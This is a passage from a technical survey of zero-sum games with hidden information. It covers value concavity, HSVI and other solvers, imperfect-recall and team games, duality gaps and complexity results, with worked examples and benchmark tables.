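The marginal m1 gives the probability of each of player 1's histories, and the conditional c1 gives the probability of each of player 2's histories given player 1's. If player 2's strategy for the remaining rounds is fixed, player 1 can find the best response separately for each private history θ1. The expected payoff of that response, ν(θ1), depends on c1 and player 2's strategy but not on m1. Player 1's overall expected payoff is the sum of m1(θ1) · ν(θ1) over all θ1, which is linear in m1.

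Player 2 chooses the strategy that makes this sum smallest. For fixed c1, V_t is therefore a minimum of linear functions of m1, which makes it concave in m1. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, V_t is convex in player 2's marginal for a fixed conditional.

Earlier examples show both shapes. In the hidden-record game, the inspector has the private information that matters on day two, and max(0, 2q − 1) is convex in q. In Coin Toss, player 1 has seen the coin, and player 2 has to guess it after Play. If the probability of heads after Play is m, always guessing heads gives player 1 a payoff of 1 − 2m, and always guessing tails gives 2m − 1. The smaller of the two is −|2m − 1|, a concave function that peaks at m = 1/2, where player 2 is least certain about the coin.

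The property gives a second explanation of the exchange within a round. Player 1's decision rule β1 changes the next marginal m1 linearly. It does not affect the next conditional c1, because player 1 knows which action they took, so the probability of choosing it cancels. The quantity in the recursion is therefore concave in β1 and, by symmetry, convex in β2. Theorems for concave-convex functions, such as the one Calder proves, allow the exchange directly, even though the quantity is not linear.

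A linear function found for one occupancy state says nothing about states with a different conditional. Delage and colleagues fill this gap with a bound on how fast the value can change:

|V_t(σ) − V_t(σ̃)| ≤ ½ · (H − t) · (r_max − r_min) · ‖σ − σ̃‖,

where ‖σ − σ̃‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For two fixed strategies, the expected payoff is an average over pairs of histories, and no two pairs can differ in payoff by more than (H − t)(r_max − r_min). Moving probability from one pair of histories to another can therefore change the average by at most this amount times the probability moved, which is half the sum of differences. Taking the maximum and minimum over strategies does not increase the change.

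The hidden-record game reaches the bound. If the violator always waits on day one, changing q from 1/2 to 1 changes two probabilities by 1/2 each, so the distance is 1. The constant is ½ · 1 · 2 = 1, so the bound is also 1, which equals the rise in the day-two value from 0 to 1.

### A solver that stores whole strategies

Delage and colleagues turn these results into a program by adapting heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Smith and Simmons developed for problems with one decision maker and a hidden state. The method keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value in each round.

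Each upper bound comes with a strategy of player 2 for all remaining rounds. The program stores this strategy together with a list of numbers that limit what player 1 could get against it, one for each of player 1's private histories. The lower bounds come with strategies of player 1 in the same way. An iteration has two phases:

- Going forward from the first round, the program lets each player act optimistically. Player 1 maximizes the upper bound and player 2 minimizes the lower bound, which leads to a sequence of occupancy states.
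- Going back, the program solves linear programs at these occupancy states. Their solutions include a lottery over a player's stored strategies, which the program adds to its store as a new strategy with its own guarantee.

At the start of the game both histories are empty, so there is only one occupancy state. The bounds at that state limit what each stored strategy can lose in the actual game. Once the bounds differ by at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating from the stored strategies.

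This also recovers the rule that the recursion lost. Suppose the program has stored two strategies for the violator, "violate on day 1" and "wait, then violate on day 2". Against an inspector who inspects on day 1 with probability q, the first guarantees 1 − 2q and the second 2q − 1. Choosing each with probability 1/2 guarantees 0 for every q. The program never chooses a reply on day 2 in isolation, so it does not need the gadget games that poker programs use to re-solve part of a hand.

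HSVI and re-solving also represent past play differently. Poker programs that use re-solving track the probability of every hand a player might hold, including hands that the opponent could reach only by deviating. The occupancy state in HSVI omits histories that the current strategies never produce, which makes the linear programs smaller.

Delage and colleagues prove that HSVI solves the game to within any ε above zero in finite time. Their bound on the number of iterations depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the space of occupancy states, and this number grows very rapidly as the game gets longer.

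They tested the method on five small problems. For three of them, the next table gives the time until the error fell below 1% of the largest possible difference in total payoffs or, if it was still above 1% after one hour, the percentage that remained. The linear program uses the sequence form and is exact.

| Game | Rounds | Linear program | CFR+ | HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive Tiger | 2 | 1 s | 18 s | 6 s |
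| | 4 | 14 min | no result | 4.8% |
| | 5 | no result | no result | 53.3% |
| Recycling Robot | 2 | 1 s | 30 s | 5 s |
| | 4 | 13 s | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| | 5 | no result | no result | 10.7% |
| | 6 | no result | no result | 45.5% |
| Matching pennies | 4 | 1 s | 2 s | 5 s |
| | 6 | 2 s | 1 min | 8 min |

HSVI was slower than the linear program whenever the linear program finished. It had an advantage only in the longest games, where the other methods returned nothing, and an error of 45% or 53% leaves the value very uncertain. Its clearest success is Recycling Robot with five rounds, where it can merge many equivalent histories and so keep the occupancy states small.

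### Longer games

One cause of the slow progress is the step that chooses a decision rule. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2024), in *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs*, note that the linear program for this step can have one constraint for each of the opponent's deterministic decision rules. In a game with four actions and three signals, the opponent already has 4^12, or about 17 million, such rules in the second round. HSVI avoids listing them all by using only the rules it has already encountered.

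Escudie and colleagues use a stronger property of the value, which Cunha and others proved in 2023. When player 1's strategy is fixed, player 2 can respond separately to each of their private histories. The payoff is therefore a sum over player 2's histories, where each term is a minimum of linear functions of what player 2 knows about the state and player 1's history. The value is the maximum of these sums over player 1's strategies. The linear program then needs one group of constraints per history instead of one constraint per complete decision rule, so its size grows polynomially with the number of histories.

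The resulting program improves the value at a sample of occupancy states, working from the last round to the first, and then enlarges the sample. Its error is at most proportional to the largest distance between any occupancy state and the nearest one in the sample. In the seven-round Recycling Robot game, it found a value of 0.48. HSVI could only place the value between −1.3 and 2.5 in the time allowed, and CFR+ ran out of memory.

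The results for games this long are single numbers without error bounds, so their accuracy is hard to judge. Matching pennies allows a check because its exact value can be calculated by hand. The version in these tests pays 2 for two heads, like the example with the value 1/5 in the section on the 1928 theorem. In each round after the first, player 2 guesses what player 1 showed in the round before, and neither player ever learns the results. The guesses don't affect each other, so the value of a game with H rounds is (H − 1)/5. For ten rounds this is 1.8, which matches the result from the basic version of the program. A faster version that discards some of the sampled occupancy states gives 1.17 for five rounds, where the correct value is 0.8. Escudie and colleagues acknowledge that discarding sampled states gives up the theoretical guarantee.

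### What both players know

An occupancy state covers all private histories, even when the players share most of their information, as in poker, where both see the bets and the public cards. In *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, Kartik and Nayyar (2019) divide each player's information into a common part and a private part. They replace each player with a virtual player who sees only the common part and chooses a prescription, a rule that assigns action probabilities to every possible private part. The state of their recursion is the common belief, which is the probability distribution over the hidden state and both private parts, given the common information.

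If all information is public, the belief is certain and the method reduces to Shapley's recursion. If the players have no common information, the belief covers the same private histories as the occupancy state. The method helps most in games between these two cases, because the common information splits one large problem into many smaller ones.

In Kartik and Nayyar's model, common information never disappears, and a player can update their private information from its previous content, the latest action and the new signal. The model doesn't require perfect recall, so a player may forget private information, and the game may then have no value over behaviour strategies. Older methods of this kind assumed that the common belief does not depend on the strategies. That assumption fails in the hidden-record game, where the belief about the inspection is q, and it can fail when players share their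 information with a delay.

Kartik and Nayyar instead add information. In their expanded game, the virtual players also see all past prescriptions, so both can calculate the common belief. They prove that

maxmin of the original game ≤ maxmin of the expanded game ≤ minmax of the expanded game ≤ minmax of the original game.

Suppose player 1 has a strategy that guarantees some payoff in the original game. Player 1 can use the same strategy in the expanded game, ignoring the extra information. Player 2 gains nothing from seeing the prescriptions, because a best response to a known strategy already takes them into account. Player 1 can therefore guarantee at least as much in the expanded game as in the original. The last inequality follows from the same argument applied to player 2.

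Two recursions, one with max min and one with min max in each round, compute the two middle numbers. If the original game has a value, as it does with perfect recall, all four numbers are equal, which is why treating decision rules as public gives the right value. If it has no value, the recursions show only what the players cannot achieve. Player 1 cannot guarantee more than the max min result, and player 2 cannot hold player 1 below the min max result. Neither recursion provides a strategy that reaches these limits in the original game, where the decision rules are hidden.

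A player who knows everything can use the recursion directly if the opponent has no private information. In Coin Toss, a small example, let player 1 choose Play with probability a after heads and b after tails. Selling contributes (b − a)/4 to the expected payoff, and the game after Play contributes −|a − b|/2. The sum reaches its maximum of 0 whenever a = b, so every such strategy is optimal, including "always sell" and "always play". Player 1 knows a and b, and so can always calculate the belief that the recursion requires.

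Player 2 cannot do this. If a = b, both sides of the coin are equally likely after Play, so every guess is a best reply, and the recursion does not identify the optimal strategy of guessing heads with probability 1/4. Kartik and Nayyar prove in general that their recursion gives an optimal strategy for the fully informed player. At each moment, this strategy depends only on the current state and the common information.

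### Noisy measurements of a moving target

In engineering problems, the hidden state is often a list of real numbers, such as the position and velocity of a spacecraft. In a linear-quadratic game, the state changes linearly with the players' controls plus random noise, and the payoff is a quadratic function of the state and the controls. Each player sees only a private, noisy measurement. Because there are infinitely many possible measurements, each player has infinitely many possible private histories after a single round, and the proof for finite games no longer applies.

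If only one player acts, the well-known solution is to estimate the state and apply a linear rule to the estimate. The player can design the estimator and the rule separately. With two players, this is no longer possible, because player 1's estimate depends on player 2's controls, which depend on player 2's own estimate. Player 1 therefore needs an estimate of player 2's estimate, player 2 needs an estimate of that, and so on without end.

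Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information*, stop this regress by having each player assume that the other's estimate is the same as their own. Each player keeps one estimate of n numbers and applies a linear rule to it. The algorithm alternates between computing the estimators forward in time with the rules fixed and computing the rules backward in time with the estimators fixed, until the two are consistent with each other.

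The result is meant to be a saddle point among linear strategies with n-dimensional estimates. If it is, the minimum and maximum can be interchanged over those strategies, but the resulting value may differ from the value over all strategies. Guan and colleagues note that linear strategies are not optimal in general when the players have different information, and they describe their assumption about the other player's estimate as their most restrictive.

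In a second paper of the same year, *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information*, they allow the regress to continue. One player begins by doing nothing, and the players then take turns choosing a best response. The first response needs an estimate with n numbers. The next must also track the opponent's estimate, so it needs 2n, and every further response adds another n. They apply this method to a chase between two spacecraft that can also disturb each other's measurements.

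In the simulated examples, the value settled after only a few responses, since the higher-order estimates are hard to observe and to influence. The simulations don't prove that this happens in general. In matching pennies, players who take turns responding with pure strategies cycle forever.

Guan and colleagues write that they know of no round-by-round method for general games without common information. The recursion over occupancy states is such a method for finite games, since it requires no common information. Its limits are that it has to list many histories and that no player can observe the occupancy state during play.

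## A forgetful player and two uncoordinated teams

In finite games with perfect recall, the minimum and maximum over behaviour strategies can be swapped without changing the value, because by Kuhn's theorem every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Without perfect recall, swapping them can change the value, even in a game with only three choices between 0 and 1. The same can happen with teams whose members share a payoff but have to randomize separately.

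### Forgetting the first choice

Player 1 chooses 0 or 1, forgets the choice, and then chooses 0 or 1 again. Player 2 sees neither choice and guesses 0 or 1. Player 1 gets 1 if the two choices agree and differ from the guess, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 knows whether the current choice is the first or the second, but at the second choice the positions "chose 0" and "chose 1" lie in the same information set, so Player 1 has four plans.

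| Player 1's plan | Player 2 guesses 0 | Player 2 guesses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, then 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, then 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, then 1 | 1 | 0 |

The game has a value in mixed strategies, by von Neumann's theorem. Player 1 draws "0, then 0" or "1, then 1" with probability 1/2 each and gets an expected payoff of 1/2 against either guess. Player 2 holds player 1 to 1/2 by guessing 0 or 1 with equal probability.

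Player 1 can follow this mixed strategy only if the result of the draw is still available after player 1 forgets, for example on a written note. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues treat such a note as a form of memory and therefore study behaviour strategies, in which the two choices are independent. Let a and b be the probabilities that player 1 chooses 1 the first and the second time. The expected payoff is ab if player 2 guesses 0 and (1 − a)(1 − b) if player 2 guesses 1. The product of these payoffs is a(1 − a) · b(1 − b), which is at most 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. Both equal 1/4 when a = b = 1/2, so the maxmin value is 1/4.

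Now let player 2 commit first, guessing 1 with probability g. Player 1 can earn 1 − g by playing two 1s or g by playing two 0s, and no other reply earns more than the larger of these. Player 2 minimizes that larger payoff by choosing g = 1/2, so the minmax value is 1/2.

| Strategies allowed | Maxmin value | Minmax value | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Behaviour | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
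| Mixed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Forgetting hurts player 1 only when player 1 commits to a strategy first. A player who replies to a known strategy has a best reply that doesn't randomize, so the two choices don't need to be coordinated.

Since the two values differ, no pair of behaviour strategies is a saddle point. Tewolde and colleagues show this directly for a penalty-kick version. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, after forgetting the first choice, and scores only if both choices agree and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. A goal pays 3 and anything else −1, so the values 1/4 and 1/2 become 0 and 1. In an equilibrium neither player could favour a side, since the other would exploit it. If both players choose sides with equal probability, the shooter gets 0 on average but could get 1 by always shooting left. Wichardt (2008) gave the first example of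 this kind in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*.

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that if neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, the duality gap is at most 2ε. In the game with 0 and 1 the gap is 1/4, so whatever behaviour strategies the players use, at least one can gain 1/8 or more by deviating.

### Where convexity is lost

Let s be the probability that player 1 chooses 1 twice, and t the probability that player 1 chooses 0 twice. The expected payoff is s(1 − g) + tg, which is linear in s and t. A mixed strategy can produce any nonnegative s and t with s + t ≤ 1, and these pairs fill a triangle. A behaviour strategy can produce only the pairs with

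√s + √t ≤ 1.

This smaller region contains the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint (1/2, 1/2), because its edge bends inward between them. Along the line s = t, the region extends only to (1/4, 1/4), while the triangle extends to (1/2, 1/2). The region is closed and bounded and the payoff is linear, so convexity is the only hypothesis of the minimax theorem that fails.

In terms of a and b, the behaviour strategies form a square, which is convex, but the payoff lacks von Neumann's property (K). Against g = 1/2, choosing 1 twice and choosing 0 twice both earn 1/2, while the strategy halfway between them earns 1/4. Realization weights solved a similar problem with the Queen in three-card poker, but they do not solve this one. If player 1 remembered the first choice, the weights for "1, then 1" and "0, then 1" could vary independently. A forgetful player must choose 1 with the same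 probability b in both cases, so the weights must be ab and (1 − a)b. These weights are products of two unknowns, and the set of possible weights is not convex.

*Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues, 2016) adds such equations to the sequence-form linear program. Its algorithm approximates each product by fixing one factor digit by digit, and narrows down the remaining possibilities by branch and bound. It typically solves random games with up to 5,000 positions within a few minutes, although the number of steps can grow exponentially. The paper also gives a game in which counterfactual regret minimization may produce a strategy that is arbitrarily worse than the maxmin strategy.

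A player may even forget whether they have already moved. In a puzzle that Tewolde and colleagues adapt from the literature, a driver passes three exits that look the same and cannot remember whether any have gone by. Only the third exit leads home, which is worth 6. A plan names one action per information set, so the driver either always exits or always continues, and every mixture of these two plans earns 0. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 at each exit earns 6 · (2/3)² · 1/3 = 8/9 on average. Behaviour strategies can therefore do better than mixed strategies when a play can pass through the same information set twice. The rest of this section excludes such games.

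### Teammates as a forgetful player

*Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) presents the game with 0 and 1 as a contest between a team of two and an opponent. Each player secretly turns a penny to heads or tails, and each teammate receives 1 if all three pennies match and 0 otherwise. The teammates cannot communicate. This is the forgetful player's game with the opponent's choices renamed and a different teammate making each of the forgetful player's choices, so the team's maxmin value is again 1/4 and its minmax value 1/2.

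Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, show that we can translate between teams and forgetful players in general. If we merge a team into one player, that player has to forget at each decision what only the other members know. Conversely, we can assign each information set of a forgetful player to a separate teammate. A behaviour strategy then corresponds to teammates who randomize independently, and a mixed strategy to teammates who share a random draw.

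The two versions differ in who can deviate. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nash's theorem guarantees one in every finite game, because each player's mixed strategies form a convex set and the payoff is linear in them. In the game with pennies, if everyone chooses heads with probability 1/2, a teammate who switches to heads alone still gets 1/4, so this is an equilibrium. The teammates would raise their payoff to 1/2 by switching to heads together, but a Nash equilibrium does not have to rule out gains from joint deviations. The forgetful player can change both choices together, which is why that version has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

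One could also treat each decision of a forgetful player as made by a separate "self". Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, define several kinds of equilibrium based on this idea and prove that every finite game has at least one of each.

Different Nash equilibria of a team game can give the team different payoffs. If both teammates show heads and the opponent shows tails, the team gets 0, and neither teammate can do better by switching alone because the pennies still would not all match. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that the ratio of the team's best equilibrium payoff to its worst can therefore be infinite.

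### The team-maxmin equilibrium

In *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, von Stengel and Koller (1997) proposed a solution for a team that faces a single adversary. The teammates choose independent mixed strategies that give the team the highest security level, and the adversary chooses a best response that makes all the players' strategies together a Nash equilibrium.

Such a response always exists. One way to see this is to apply the minimax theorem to small changes in the team's strategies. Let x be team strategies that reach the highest security level v. Suppose the teammates move a small distance from x towards other strategies x′. To first order, the payoff changes by the sum of the changes that each teammate would cause by moving alone. Let L(x′, y) be the payoff of x against the adversary's strategy y, plus the sum of what each teammate would gain by switching alone to their strategy in x′.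 L is linear in x′ and in y, so we can exchange its minimum and maximum.

If some x′ made L greater than v for every y, a small enough step towards x′ would raise the team's security level above v, which is impossible. The maxmin value of L is therefore v, and by the minimax theorem the adversary has a strategy y* that keeps L at or below v for every x′. Setting x′ = x shows that y* is a best response to x. Letting x′ differ from x for only one teammate shows that no teammate can gain by deviating alone, so x and y* form a Nash equilibrium.

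No equilibrium gives the team more than v. In any equilibrium the adversary plays a best response, so the team's payoff is the security level of its strategies, which is at most v. In the game with pennies, every player chooses heads or tails with equal probability in the team-maxmin equilibrium, and the team gets 1/4. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extends the existence result to games with infinitely many strategies, under conditions that include compact and convex strategy sets.

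A game can have an equilibrium without having a value. The adversary's equilibrium strategy holds the team to 1/4 only as long as the teammates don't change their strategies together. If they do, the adversary can guarantee only that the team gets at most 1/2.

### Two teams of k players

The gap can be much larger if both sides are teams. Schulman and Vazirani (2017), in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, consider two teams of k players, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. One of their motivations comes from biology, where a species can be modelled as a team of genes that vary independently. In their main example, team 1 maximizes the payoff and team 2 minimizes it, as follows:

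- If all members of each team agree among themselves, team 1 gets 1 if the teams' choices differ and −1 if they are the same.
- If only one team agrees, that team wins 1 from the other.
- If neither team agrees, the payoff is 0.

With k = 1 this is matching pennies. For larger k, suppose that team 2 commits first and that its members choose 0 with probabilities p1, …, pk. If all members of team 1 choose 0, they lose only if team 2 also chooses 0 unanimously, so their expected payoff is

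1 − 2 · p1 · p2 · … · pk.

If they all choose 1, it is the same expression with 1 − p1, …, 1 − pk in place of p1, …, pk. Multiplying the two products together gives k factors of the form p(1 − p), each at most 1/4, so the smaller product is at most 2^(−k). Team 1 can therefore always get at least 1 − 2^(1−k). Team 2 can hold Team 1 to exactly this by having every member choose each option with probability 1/2, so the minmax value is 1 − 2^(1−k).

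Exchanging the teams' roles gives a maxmin value of −(1 − 2^(1−k)). The duality gap is

2(1 − 2^(1−k)).

| Players per team | Team 1 commits first | Team 2 commits first | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | −3/4 | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| 5 | −15/16 | 15/16 | 15/8 |
| 10 | −511/512 | 511/512 | 511/256 |

Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 2. With ten players per team, it is within 1/256 of 2, because a team that commits first almost always fails to agree. If each team could toss its own shared coin and have all its players follow it, both teams could guarantee 0 and there would be no gap.

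The game still has a Nash equilibrium, in which all 2k players choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and the expected payoff is 0. If one member of team 1 always chooses 0 instead, the team agrees as often as before, so the expected payoff does not change. With two players per team, the expected payoff would rise to 1/2 if both members of team 1 switched to 0.

### Bounds on the gap

No game with two actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1 has a larger gap. To prove this, Schulman and Vazirani start from a team's optimal strategy P with shared randomness. They construct independent strategies that give every joint action at least 2^(1−k) times its probability under P. The team then plays P with probability 2^(1−k), in effect, and loses at most 1 otherwise. If V is the value with shared randomness, team 1 can guarantee at least

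2^(1−k) · V − (1 − 2^(1−k)),

which is (1 + V)(1 − 2^(1−k)) less than V. By the same argument, team 2 gives up at most (1 − V)(1 − 2^(1−k)). The sum of the two losses is the bound on the gap.

Keeping each teammate's individual probabilities from P would not be enough. Suppose that under P, two teammates both choose 0 with probability 0.02 and both choose 1 with probability 0.98. If each independently chose 0 with probability 0.02, both would do so with probability only 0.0004. Schulman and Vazirani replace a probability p of at most 1/2 with (2p)^(1/k)/2, which is 0.1 here. Both teammates then choose 0 with probability 0.01, half of 0.02, as the proof requires.

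If each player has m > 2 actions, the largest possible gap is at most 2(1 − m^(1−k)) and at least

2(1 − m^(−(1−o(1))k)),

where o(1) stands for a term that goes to zero as k grows. For the lower bound, Schulman and Vazirani draw a fixed number of joint actions at random and decide for each pair of them which one beats the other. A team that chooses a joint action on this list beats a team that does not. Teammates who randomize independently can give a substantial probability to only a few joint actions on the list. The paper uses a theorem of Paul Erdős to arrange the contest so that, for every small group of joint actions, some other one on the list beats them all. The team that commits second picks that one and almost always wins. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, extend these results to teams of different sizes and to players with different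 numbers of actions.

Players could also commit one at a time, alternating between the teams in some order. In the example with unanimous choices, if two members of one team commit before anyone on the other team, the other team can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/2, however large the teams are. Schulman and Vazirani describe other games in which swapping two neighbours in the order changes the value by at most a constant multiple of 1/k, yet the gap stays above a fixed positive number as the teams grow.

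### Agreeing on a plan before play

Teammates can recover the value by sharing a random draw before the game. In Farina's description, they write several joint plans, each with a complete pure strategy for every member, and put each plan in an envelope. Just before play they pick an envelope at random, with probabilities that the opponent may know. They need not meet at that point, because a shared clock can seed a random number generator. In the game with pennies, one envelope with "both heads" and one with "both tails" guarantee 1/2.

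The distributions over envelopes form a convex set and the payoff is linear in their probabilities, so the 1928 theorem applies again, with joint plans as rows. Game theorists call the resulting saddle point a team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation. If both sides are teams, each needs its own shared draw, hidden from the other team.

Teammates can also use a shared draw to hide information. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, chance picks a bit, 0 or 1, and shows it to Ann. She publicly announces a bit, which may differ from the one she saw. Her teammate Bob and their opponent Carl then each guess the original bit. The team gets 1 if Bob is right and Carl is wrong, and −1 otherwise.

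Without a shared draw, Bob and Carl learn the same thing from the announcement. If, given the announcement, the correct answer is 1 with probability q, and Bob guesses 1 with probability r, the team wins with probability qr if Carl guesses 0 and (1 − q)(1 − r) if Carl guesses 1. As before, the smaller of these is at most 1/4, so the team's maxmin value is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob toss a coin before the game. After heads Ann announces the true bit, and after tails she announces the opposite, which Bob reverses. Bob is always right, while Carl learns nothing and is wrong half the time. The value of the game with a shared draw is 0.

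### The cost of private cards

The team's linear program would be enormous if it had an envelope for every combination of plans. If the teammates have no private information, a coordinator can make their decisions one at a time, as a single player with perfect recall would. Private cards make this harder because the coordinator must not use a card that only one teammate can see. Like the virtual players in Kartik and Nayyar's recursion, the coordinator has to choose a prescription, which assigns an action to each card the teammate might hold. With 12 possible cards and two actions, a single decision has 2^12 = 4,096 prescriptions.

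Carminati and colleagues turn this into an equivalent game with perfect recall. At each decision the coordinator knows only a belief, the set of positions that fit the prescriptions so far and everything the whole team has observed. Different sequences of prescriptions can lead to the same belief. Storing each belief only once turns the coordinator's decision tree into a smaller diagram in which branches can rejoin. If the original tree has N positions and at most b actions at each, the diagram has at most

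N · (b + 1)^(c+1)

edges. The number c measures how much the teammates' private information differs. It counts the information sets in which they may last have acted, given only what all of them know. In three-player versions of Kuhn's poker with r cards, a team of two has c = 2r.

The next table gives results for two teammates against one opponent. The times include set-up and are for reaching an error of at most 0.0001. The last column is for column generation, an older method that starts with a few joint plans and repeatedly solves an integer program to find a better one to add.

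| Game | Positions | c | Edges in the team's diagram | Time with the diagram | Time with column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 6 cards | 3,001 | 12 | 336,944 | 1.2 s | 0.1 s |
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 15,564,765 | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | out of memory | no result | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, up to 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 4,183,685 | 43 s | over 6 h |
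| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 13,749,608 | 2 min 31 s | 3 h 19 min |

The amount of private information matters more here than the size of the tree. The diagram handles a Leduc game with over a million positions in under a minute, but fails on a poker game with 33,001 positions and 12 cards. An exact solution of this kind is infeasible for bridge, because each partner may hold any of about 635 billion hands, which makes c greater than a trillion.

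The exponential growth is probably unavoidable. Carminati and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability is true, no algorithm can solve these games in time 2^(o(c)) times a polynomial in the size of the tree. They can replace b + 1 with 3 if the players remember all their own actions, as they do in poker.

### How hard the problems are

In 1992 Koller and Megiddo proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. Forgetting can make the problem this hard even without an opponent. For example, a game can be built from a list of clauses such as "x or not y or z". One clause is drawn at random, and the player must give a truth value for each of its three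 variables in turn, knowing only which variable the current question is about. The player wins if the answers make the clause true. A plan assigns a truth value to each variable, so the player can win with certainty only if a single assignment makes every clause true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a classic NP-hard problem. Tewolde and colleagues add that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, even finding the best achievable payoff to within a fixed error below 1/8 is NP-hard.

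Koller and Megiddo also found that an optimal behaviour strategy may need irrational probabilities. For example, if we change one payoff in the forgetful player's game so that choosing 1 twice against a guess of 0 pays 2, the security level becomes the smaller of 2ab and (1 − a)(1 − b). It is highest at a = b = √2 − 1, where it equals 6 − 4√2, or about 0.343. By contrast, a matrix game with rational payoffs always has a rational value, such as the changed game's value of 2/3 over mixed strategies.

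The difficulty depends on whether teammates share a random draw and on whether the other side is also a team.

| Problem | Team against one player | Team against team |
|---|---|---|
| Value with a shared draw, in a game tree | NP-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Maxmin value without a shared draw, in a game tree | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| An approximate Nash equilibrium, with one simultaneous choice | CLS-complete | PPAD-complete |

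A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there a strategy that works against every reply?", for which even checking a proposed answer can be NP-hard. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a computer could solve quickly with a solver for NP problems, and computer scientists believe it is the smaller class. The shared draw makes the problem easier in this sense because it restores the linear program, and an NP solver can find the inequalities that matter. Carminati and colleagues proved both results for two teams.

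It is also hard to decide whether a zero-sum game with imperfect recall has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen proved in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance* that the problem is NP-hard even without chance moves, and Tewolde and colleagues showed that it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

In team games where everyone chooses once, simultaneously, a Nash equilibrium always exists, but finding one is difficult. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for a team against a single adversary, using the idea behind the team-maxmin equilibrium. The proof that a team-maxmin equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium needs only that no small change in the team's strategies raises its security level. An algorithm can therefore improve the team's strategies step by step until no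 small change raises the security level, then compute the adversary's strategy with a linear program. The result is approximately a Nash equilibrium, but may be worse for the team than the team-maxmin equilibrium.

This places the problem in CLS, a class of problems that can be solved by local improvement of a continuous function, though this may take very many steps. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem is CLS-complete even for a team of two. It also gives a game between two players and an adversary in which the only Nash equilibrium has irrational probabilities.

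The case of two teams remained open until June 2026, when Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two teams of two players. It is therefore as hard as in an arbitrary game, where the players' interests need not be opposed. The result holds even if the payoff is a sum of terms that each involve only two players, and even if the permitted error shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game. Whether it holds for a fixed error is still open.

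### The measured cost of not correlating

Basilico and colleagues measure how much a team loses without a shared draw by dividing its value with correlation by its team-maxmin value. For n players, including the adversary, with m actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, they prove that the ratio is at most m^(n−2). The ratio reaches this bound in games where the team gets 1 if all players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. In these games the team can guarantee 1/m with a shared draw and only 1/m^(n−1) without one. In the game with three pennies, these values are 1/2 and 1/4.

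On randomly generated games, the loss was much smaller. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 games for each of many sizes, with three to five players and up to 150 actions each. The average ratio stayed close to 1, and for three players it approached about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. These figures slightly overstate the loss, because the team-maxmin value for larger games was only a lower bound. In random games, unlike the game with pennies, a team rarely loses much by failing to agree on one exact combination. In games modelled on price competition between firms, correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions increased.

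Although the loss was small, good independent strategies were hard to find. For three players, a general solver found the exact optimum only up to about 15 actions. A faster method fixes the strategies of all teammates but one, finds that teammate's best strategy with a linear program, and repeats this for the others. For three players it came very close to the general solver's results, but how well it does depends on the starting point. In the game with pennies, if both teammates start with heads, neither can raise the team's security level alone, so it stays at 0.

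## Repeated games with private information

The previous section's games with a forgetful player or teams lacked a value because separate choices could not be coordinated. Players who act alone and remember everything can coordinate their choices, so a finite game between them always has a value. How much a player gains from private information depends on the number of rounds, because using it in one round reveals it to the opponent for all later rounds. If the game has no last round and both players have private information, the maxmin and minmax values can differ again.

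Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of repeated games with private information for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Sorin writes in *Reviews and Comments* that their 1966 to 1968 reports laid the foundations of the field, although few people could get them until they were published as a book in 1995.

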